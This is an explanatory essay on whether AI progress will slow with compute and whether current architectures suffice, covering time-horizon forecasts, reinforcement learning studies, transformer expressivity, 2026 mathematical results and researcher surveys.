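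Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model starts from two equations. The first makes the time horizon, H, depend on effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, S:

H = F(S × C)

Here F can be any smooth function. Let e be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then:

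growth of H = e × (growth of C + growth of S)

Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so compute that quadruples each year grows twice as fast as compute that doubles.

The second equation describes research. The rate at which algorithms improve depends on experimental compute, X, which developers use to try out ideas, and on how much they have already discovered:

growth of S = k × X^p / S^q

The exponent p measures how much extra experiments help, and q measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If X grows steadily, the growth of S settles at the rate that keeps X^p and S^q rising equally fast. Below that rate the numerator pulls ahead and research speeds up. Above it, the denominator pulls ahead and research slows. The settled rate is therefore:

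growth of S = (p/q) × growth of X

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms approach this rate with a half-life of months. If training and experimental compute keep fixed shares of a company's research and development (R&D) compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting into the earlier equation gives:

growth of H = e × (1 + p/q) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. This is only possible if e was constant too, which makes F a power law and the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute.

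Suppose compute has been quadrupling each year and now only doubles, which halves its growth rate. A horizon that doubled every 7 months will then double every 14 months, so its yearly gain falls from a factor of about 3.3 to about 1.8. Nesov's scenario has a sharper slowdown, with the growth of training systems falling from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year. If R&D compute slowed in the same proportion, the doubling time would stretch from 7 months to about 26. In both cases, the same proportional increase in effective compute still produces as much ability as before.

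Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer varied the compute but kept the algorithms nearly the same, so if e is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for family and benchmark. The data covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the trend levelled off at the top of that range.

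A changing balance between model size and data may explain part of that levelling. Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. The researchers used the Chinchilla formula to work out the least compute that would have reached each model's loss, and replotted the results. The single slope then explained 94.9% of the variation, though a curve with slightly diminishing returns explained 97.2%. This evidence is limited because there were only two model families and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

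The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, AI completes tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. AI can do only shorter tasks at that reliability on any given date, so more of the progress to month-long tasks happens after compute growth slows. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

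Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that only compute limits the discovery of better algorithms, so adding AI researchers cannot speed it up. They also tried including human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. The result hardly changed, with halving the growth of compute cutting the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But AI labour could grow far faster than the number of human researchers did.

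### Why horizons now grow faster than the model predicts

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Horizons are therefore growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old seven-month trend. If the model were right and only compute had changed, compute growth would have to have risen from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold. But spending on compute at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing only three- to fourfold a year.

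Some of the difference could come from measurement. METR (2026) warned in January that its trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Errors in the human times probably matter less. ErnestScribbler’s (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and other uncertainties. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Reducing the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would take a much larger error.

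Other measures have also accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, including the time horizon, the best fit was one trend for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived together, so the data don't show how much each contributed. Developers could increase both very quickly at first because they started from a small base, but they cannot keep up that pace once the two take up a large share of total compute.

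The model rules out AI research labour as an explanation. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes its findings. Benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI doing research accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. The public cannot check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

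Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, although compute could still become the bottleneck later. The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the formula, because in the version with human researchers, labour would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year to produce a 3.6-month doubling while compute grew four- or fivefold. So either AI labour has expanded enormously or some of the acceleration came from better training methods. Better training methods very likely contributed before October 2025, and both explanations probably apply now.

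The model's forecasts are therefore outdated. If a horizon of 27 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027, six years before the 2033 forecast. The prediction that slower compute would slow progress still looks sound, but the size of the effect now depends on how far AI labour can replace experiments. The recent speed also makes people more likely to mistake a slowdown for a limit of scaling. If the doubling time went back from 3.6 months to seven, growth would roughly halve, and many people would think scaling had reached its limit, even though progress would only have returned to its rate from 2019 to 2025.

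### Whether benchmark gains reach real work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models could keep improving on them while making little progress elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's latest study. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's April study, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. This benchmark tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a modest acceleration.

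Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' time horizons on real research are far shorter than METR's figures and that the gap is widening. The argument draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best public models succeed about half the time when the work would take a person 27 hours. Some gap is expected, because real tasks depend on context that a newcomer lacks.

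In the same OpenAI data, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to twice that in October, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Lower loss is clearly still bringing useful abilities at OpenAI. If that stops, results of this kind should show it before most benchmarks do.

### Three earlier reports of a wall

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks of different difficulty, so scores can keep rising after models have mastered the easy ones. The index can therefore be used to check past claims against later results. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards.

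| Release | Model | Score | Reasoning-model trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

In late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Obsolete Newsletter cited this alongside a report in *The Information* about Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. Orion beat earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and it might be no better at coding. Employees blamed a shortage of good data. Some commentators concluded that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall. The newsletter limited that conclusion to pretraining and noted that OpenAI's o1, which reasons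 at length before it answers, might offer another way forward. The Centre for Future Generations made the same distinction at the time in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*.

The narrower conclusion held up better. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6. That was 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning, but o1 had already reached 142.7. The later loss figures partly support Sutskever, since most of OpenAI's models improved little at pretraining in this period. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss, thezvi notes, was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. This fits the scaling law, which predicts that a larger model will have a lower loss. The practical problem was that improving a model through pretraining had come to cost much more than improving it through reasoning.

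GPT-5's score was almost exactly on the trend when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but many users and commentators found it a smaller step than its name had led them to expect, and some concluded that scaling had stalled. It scored 24 points above GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, but only 3 points above o3, released that April. Frequent releases had divided the large gain since GPT-4 into small steps, and people judged GPT-5 by its improvement over the most recent model.

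Epoch AI fitted this trend later, using data that included models released after GPT-5. An observer in October 2025 would have had some reason for doubt, because GPT-5 Pro had raised the record by only 0.3 points in two months. GPT-5 Pro was 2 points below the later trend, though still within the range where Epoch AI would expect 90% of new records to fall. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro was back on the trend.

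In December 2025, Shukla's *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, against estimated training compute and drew an S-shaped curve that flattened near 95%. On this curve, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI and concluded that scaling alone no longer leads to AGI. He expected progress to continue through longer reasoning, better training methods and more efficient architectures.

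The flattening comes mostly from the method. No score can exceed 100%, so any realistic curve has to level off, even if the models' abilities grow without limit. Shukla chose the S-shape in advance and anchored it to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla law that is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.154. The larger exponent makes the remaining error shrink too quickly, so the curve reaches its ceiling too soon.

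Harder tests showed no such limit. Claude Opus 4.1, near the flat part of Shukla's curve, scored 144.4 on Epoch AI's index. Ten months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. That 18-point gain matched the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.1, which took 29 months.

None of the three claims rested on a public comparison of loss with compute. The late-2024 reports came closest, but they relied on what insiders told journalists. The next claim could still be correct even though these three were false alarms, and a real limit might look much like them in its first few months.

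### A procedure for a slowdown in 2030

1. **Check that the slowdown is larger than ordinary noise.** Compare at least a year of releases with the earlier trend, on several measures. A single disappointing model or a quiet quarter is weak evidence. Include unreleased models if developers disclose them, because a company may hold back its best one.

2. **Check that the tests still have room.** Look for scores that bunch near the maximum, and find out how many questions have wrong answers. In May 2026 METR marked horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks at the time were too short. If newer models pull ahead on harder tests, the old benchmark has run out of room.

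3. **Calculate how much slower inputs would slow progress.** Multiply the old doubling time of the horizon by the logarithm of the old yearly growth factor of compute, and divide by the logarithm of the new one. For example, if compute growth fell from 4 to 1.4 times a year, a 3.6-month doubling would become about 15 months. An observed doubling time of 12 months would then need no further explanation. One of 40 months would. The estimate is rough, since it leaves out AI research labour and any change of training method.

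4. **Compare loss with compute.** Use models that one developer trained with the same recipe and tested on the same data, and allow for repeated text. If the largest models still have a higher loss than the formula predicts from their parameters and tokens, the scaling law has probably failed for that recipe. If the developer publishes no such figures, leave this possibility open.

5. **If loss is still falling as predicted, look at real work.** Check whether new models do better on unfamiliar tasks without automatic scoring, such as the research tasks that OpenAI tracks. If they have stopped improving there, more scaling of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the next step is to identify the missing ability and what might supply it.

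## Whether the abilities AI still lacks require a new architecture

People who doubt that scaling is enough usually name five abilities that AI still lacks: learning from little data, learning continuously, forming new concepts, understanding causes, and exercising reliable judgement over long tasks. In a 2025 report, summarised in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 researchers described current architectures as weak at long-term planning, continual learning, remembering past events and causal reasoning.

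Fixing a weakness requires a new architecture only if neither different training nor outside tools would work. Researchers can check whether training is responsible by training the same network in different ways. If one resulting model can do a task that another cannot, the architecture did not cause the failure. Theorists can sometimes prove that no parameter settings would let a particular architecture do a task.

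### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of successive steps it can carry out doesn't grow with the length of the input. Some problems need more successive steps as they get longer. For example, a person following five cups through a long series of swaps updates the cups' positions after every swap.

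Theorists make this precise by comparing the transformer with a circuit of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews the main result, which is that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which checks whether more than half of the inputs are 1. To prove the result, theorists build a small circuit for each calculation in a layer and then join the layers. Because the number of layers is constant, the circuit's depth is too.

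Many simple problems probably lie outside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of simulating a finite-state machine, which updates its state after each symbol it reads, much as a person does with the cups. Another example, also used in *Let Me Think!* (2025), is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. It is unproven that these problems lie outside TC⁰, because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

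Making the network wider does not help much. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width of a fixed-depth transformer would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to escape TC⁰, whereas a small increase in depth as inputs get longer would probably be enough.

Writing intermediate steps removes much of the limit. The model writes a token, reads it back as part of its input, and continues from there, so a long chain of reasoning gives it as many successive steps as it has tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. What the model can compute then depends on how many steps it may write:

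| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Whether a path connects two points in a network |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

In the proof for polynomially many steps, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer first adds up all the past moves to get that position. It then finds the last step at which the machine was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step. Attention can do this because it lets the model look up any earlier token.

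These proofs do not establish what real models can do. The limits apply when inputs grow without bound and the number of layers stays fixed, but real inputs have a maximum length, and a model may have enough layers for every case that matters. Outsiders cannot easily check how close current models are to the limits. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) notes that large laboratories no longer publish exact layer counts, although public data suggest that layers have increased roughly in proportion to parameters.

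The positive results are also limited, because they show that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them, and some assume an idealised form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably too expensive in practice. However, a model with access to a computer can write a short program to run the loop. The proofs therefore give developers a strong reason to let models reason at length or use tools, which they already do, but only a weak reason to replace the transformer.

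### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Since suitable parameters exist, the next question is whether training can find them. Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more successful, but researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or only draws out those of the base model, meaning the model before this training. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

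pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, the measure shows how reliable a model is. With hundreds, it gives a rough picture of which problems the model can solve at all. Training can improve the first and harm the second. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and reinforcement learning makes it much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
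|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

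Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

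The cause lies partly in how the training works. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward, *r*, of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then gives each attempt a score:

score = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from problems it cannot solve.

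Partial credit can get around this. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) made programming puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots, using a new programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every puzzle in one family, even in 128 attempts at each. Training with pass-or-fail rewards also failed. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test that its program passed, before switching back to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole family.

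Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why the two experiments disagree. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the range, pass@128 rose on harder problems as well. The models also needed some familiarity with the setting of a problem. Reinforcement learning could build on simple examples of it if they made up 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little.

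Other experiments found that models learn to combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and three larger models improved too. This was average accuracy over several attempts, so some of the gain may come from more reliably solving problems the model could already sometimes solve. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve versions whose solutions had a structure they hadn't seen in training.

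Newer evidence also supports the sceptical side. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning, models trained on both strategies used the right one for each puzzle and were correct at least 95% of the time. Models trained on only one levelled off at about 50 to 60%. No model developed a new strategy. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while a method that added a few worked solutions from a teacher model raised it by 9.8 points. At least part of that gain came from the teacher.

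Researchers have also tried to reproduce the original finding, with mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) found the same crossover with up to 1,024 attempts, but a model trained with a modified method stayed ahead of the base model.

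Reinforcement learning can therefore create abilities, but mainly when pretraining has supplied the component skills and the model can earn some reward. The standard method, applied to familiar problems, mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Neither result can be attributed to the architecture, because researchers compared the same networks before and after training. Yue and colleagues also tested an existing model that DeepSeek had trained on written solutions from a stronger model. It solved a larger share of problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, although the two had the same architecture. However, all of these experiments used fairly small models, and the largest laboratories use far more reinforcement learning.

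### New concepts and the mathematical results of 2026

Even so, a sceptic can object that combining known skills is different from forming a new concept. Results from Sun and colleagues give this objection some support. Their trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but remained weak on problems that required an unconventional approach. If more training of the same kind only improves recombination, scaling would never produce the new ideas that major discoveries require.

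Mathematics is a demanding test because experts can identify which ideas in a proof are new. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to a news report that month. Genewein and colleagues also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Another item on their list is a proposed proof, in a form that a computer can check, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups.

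The most important result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it the next day.

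The result is strong evidence because a leading mathematician had said beforehand what a proof would require. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that he was "pretty sure" a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A sceptic could call a new connection recombination, but if recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, being limited to it would be much less serious than sceptics have suggested.

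It is less clear how much of the originality was Claude's. Zvi reproduces part of Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge started from two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, one of which was already new, and chose a similar setting for the full problem. Claude then made a series of advances that surprised him. One of them built on an older proof of a related result. That proof relies on a property with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so the two imitated the property with a long chain of mathematical constructions, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge therefore set the direction, but Claude contributed well beyond routine calculation.

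In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas that people had already tried. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was "completely different". The mathematician James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands that proof, so Keating's judgement could change.

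These results refute the strong claim that language models cannot contribute new ideas. They are weaker evidence about architecture, because laboratories seldom disclose their models' designs. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and Anthropic could have changed its architecture without disclosing it. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe transformers as the core of essentially all large language models in use, so that version is more likely to be a modified transformer than a wholly new design.

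This ability may not extend beyond subjects with checkable answers. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mathematics, a program can reject wrong ideas with very little computation, which helps both in training and in the search for a proof. If models turn out to be less original in other subjects, the lack of such checks would be a more likely explanation than the transformer architecture, since the same network would be doing both kinds of work.

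### Learning from little data

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that current AI systems need vast amounts of data because of their architecture. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he says they are large feedforward circuits, in which information passes only from input to output. Such circuits represent many concepts poorly, so they have to be enormous and learn each concept piece by piece, which takes a lot of data and leaves gaps. Russell's example is that ordinary players can beat Go programs supposedly far stronger than any human.

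This argument applies best to a model that answers in one pass. A model that reads back its own reasoning can apply a short procedure many times instead of storing every case separately. But it still has to learn the procedure, and Russell could reply that learning it is what takes so much data.

The reinforcement learning experiments show that how much data a model needs depends heavily on what it already knows. Cai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds, each using about 20 worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues used only 742 training puzzles, but at their standard setting of 768 attempts per training step, their model made about 350,000 attempts in the 450 steps before it suddenly improved. A pass-or-fail reward contains very little information, so at least some of this inefficiency comes from the training method. None of these experiments compares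 architectures, and a different one might learn from fewer examples.

Inefficient learning mostly raises costs where developers can generate problems and check the answers automatically. It matters more where experience is scarce or slow to gather, as in running a company or treating a rare disease, so an architecture that learned from much less data would be most valuable there.

### Learning after release

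Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, argues in *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (The Indian Express, 2026) that a model's abilities stay fixed after release, whereas people keep learning after they leave school. Developers can put past conversations and documents into the prompt, but this doesn't change the model's parameters or its lasting behaviour. They can also retrain the model on new data, which is expensive. A larger model would have the same limitation if its parameters also stayed fixed after release, so scaling alone cannot close this gap.

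Developers choose to freeze the parameters; the transformer does not require it. Updating them continually with little compute and without damaging earlier skills is difficult, and Cai and colleagues cite studies in which training on specialised material made models forget older knowledge. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems a model solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26% to 43%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The architecture could contribute to these losses, because a transformer stores most of its skills in the same parameters, so a change made for one task can disturb another. A network with a separate memory might lose less of what it has learned.

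Tools can supply some of what is missing. An agent can keep notes, search them, and load the relevant ones at the start of a task. This works well for facts and instructions but less well for skills that people learn through practice. New releases every few months also improve models in general, but a model doesn't learn the habits of a particular workplace from them. Of the five gaps, this is the strongest case for a new paradigm, though it is uncertain whether that would also require a new architecture.

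### Causal understanding

The main argument about causes is that different causal explanations can fit the same observations, so someone who only observes may have no way to choose between them. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not bring rain. A model that learns by predicting existing text is in a similar position to that observer, and more text of the same kind would not necessarily help.

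This is a limit on the data, so it would apply to any architecture trained the same way. Text is also richer than the argument implies, since it includes descriptions of experiments and their results. Reinforcement learning goes further by letting a model take actions and learn from the results. Critics such as LeCun want systems to learn much more from the physical world, which could require new designs as well as new data.

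There is little direct evidence on how well current models understand causes. In 2025, Sun and colleagues asked leading models to write programs that predict where bouncing objects will be at a given time. GPT-5 solved about 80% of the easiest problems with several objects, but only about 10% of those at medium difficulty. This suggests a weak grasp of how objects interact, though a model could also understand the collisions and make mistakes in the calculations. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date. A better test would have a model discover an unfamiliar mechanism by choosing its own experiments, and would compare different kinds of training on the same network.

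### Judgement over long tasks

If a language model agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it will complete a 100-step task in only 37% of attempts and almost never complete a 1,000-step task. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but by this reasoning they will still fail if the task is long enough.

The calculation assumes that an agent can't correct its mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning improves this kind of recovery. The researchers compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, on tasks where it acts over several turns and sees the result of each action. In ordinary situations, the trained model's next action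 was the better of the two only 47% of the time on a programming task and 43% on a navigation game. When the researchers introduced an error into the previous step, these figures rose to 67% and 66%.

Recovery led to more completed tasks. Starting from the same errors, the trained model succeeded in 39% of programming attempts, compared with 23% for the base model. Its advantage remained as the number of attempts grew, unlike in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. But the advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when few turns were allowed for correcting mistakes. Relying on later correction is a serious weakness when an action cannot be undone, such as transferring money or deleting a database.

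The network was the same before and after training, so the improvement came from the training method. Long tasks also require judgement about what is worth doing, and AI's weakness at judging research suggests that this ability has lagged behind. It is hard to train because no program can score most judgements quickly, and feedback on a strategy may take months. A new architecture would be hard to train for the same reason.

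### What researchers believe

In the best-known survey on whether scaling is enough, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question covered every current approach, though news reports often describe it as being about language models. AAAI did not ask what was missing, so a respondent who wanted better training and one who wanted to replace the transformer could give the same answer.

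The survey had 475 respondents. The Decoder reports that 67% came from academia and 53% from North America, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% worked in companies. Few respondents would have had access to unreleased models. The survey also records opinion in early 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026.

Sarma and colleagues cite a larger survey, published since then in an October 2025 paper, but its answers are older, from 2023. The median date respondents gave for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The survey asked for dates, not whether current methods were sufficient. Rewording such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

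Well-known individuals have taken more specific positions:

| Person | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | 2022 onwards | Scaling will not lead to AGI, and researchers need new architectures |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | Late 2024 | Gains from scaling up pretraining have levelled off |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | By February 2026 | Language models have both the wrong structure and the wrong training |
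| Sara Hooker, Adaption Labs | February 2026 | The transformer is "dead", but reinforcement learning still has promise |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Early 2026 | AGI will arrive within a few years, and a much better architecture remains to be found |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 |

Altman has predicted both that AGI will arrive soon and that someone will find a better architecture than the transformer, and these predictions are compatible. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that in February he told second-year students they would graduate into a world with AGI, and said the success of scaling had felt like discovering a law of physics. In another talk, he bet that someone would find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer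 improved on LSTMs, an earlier design for processing text. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads this as an admission that current designs are not enough. But in the quoted passage, Altman said only that a better design exists and suggested using AI to look for it.

Hooker said in February 2026 that making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains, but OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall about seven times as fast as before. This counts against part of her claim about the transformer, but OpenAI has not said how much of the faster decline came from larger models, so her narrower point about size could still be right. Both Hooker and Altman have a commercial interest in their views, since her company is developing systems that keep learning and his depends on investors' confidence in scaling.

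Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but has since changed that forecast and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. That inference depends on the same methods working in areas where no program can check the answers, and the evidence on most of the five gaps is also weakest in those areas.

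## How to find a new architecture and test whether it is better

If some of the missing abilities need a new architecture, developers will have to recognise one that works. This is hard because a candidate can look better than the transformer if its inventors tuned it more carefully, or worse if they tested it only on small models. A fair comparison needs to measure how much better one design is than another, and at what scale.

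### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of scale. Let A be the old method, B the new one, and C the compute used to train A. The gain f(C) is the number that makes this true:

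B trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A trained with compute C

If A needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and B needs 10¹⁹, the gain at that budget is 10.

The two scaling laws determine whether the gain changes with scale. Suppose A's reducible loss is a/C^u and B's is b/C^v. Setting the losses equal and solving for the gain gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/v) × C^(1 − u/v)

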